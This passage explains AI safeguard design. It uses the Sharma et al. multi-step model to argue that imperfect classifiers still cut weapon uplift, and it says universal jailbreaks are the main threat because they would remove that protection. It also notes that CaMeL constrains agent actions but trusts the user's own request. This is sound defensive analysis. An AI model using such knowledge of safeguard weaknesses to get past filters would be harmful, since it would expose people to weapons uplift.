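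Sharma and colleagues assume that a person with no expertise needs reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. In their simplified model, an attacker who has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps has a 0.6¹⁰ chance, or about 0.6%, of getting all ten. An imperfect filter can therefore be worth having against this attacker, although the same error rate would be unacceptable for an agent with access to a bank account. Real steps are not independent, and one method that works for most questions would remove much of this protection, which explains the focus on universal jailbreaks.

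A developer can combine the methods, since filters screen content and CaMeL controls actions. CaMeL alone does not stop a harmful request from the user, because it treats that request as the trusted source of the plan.
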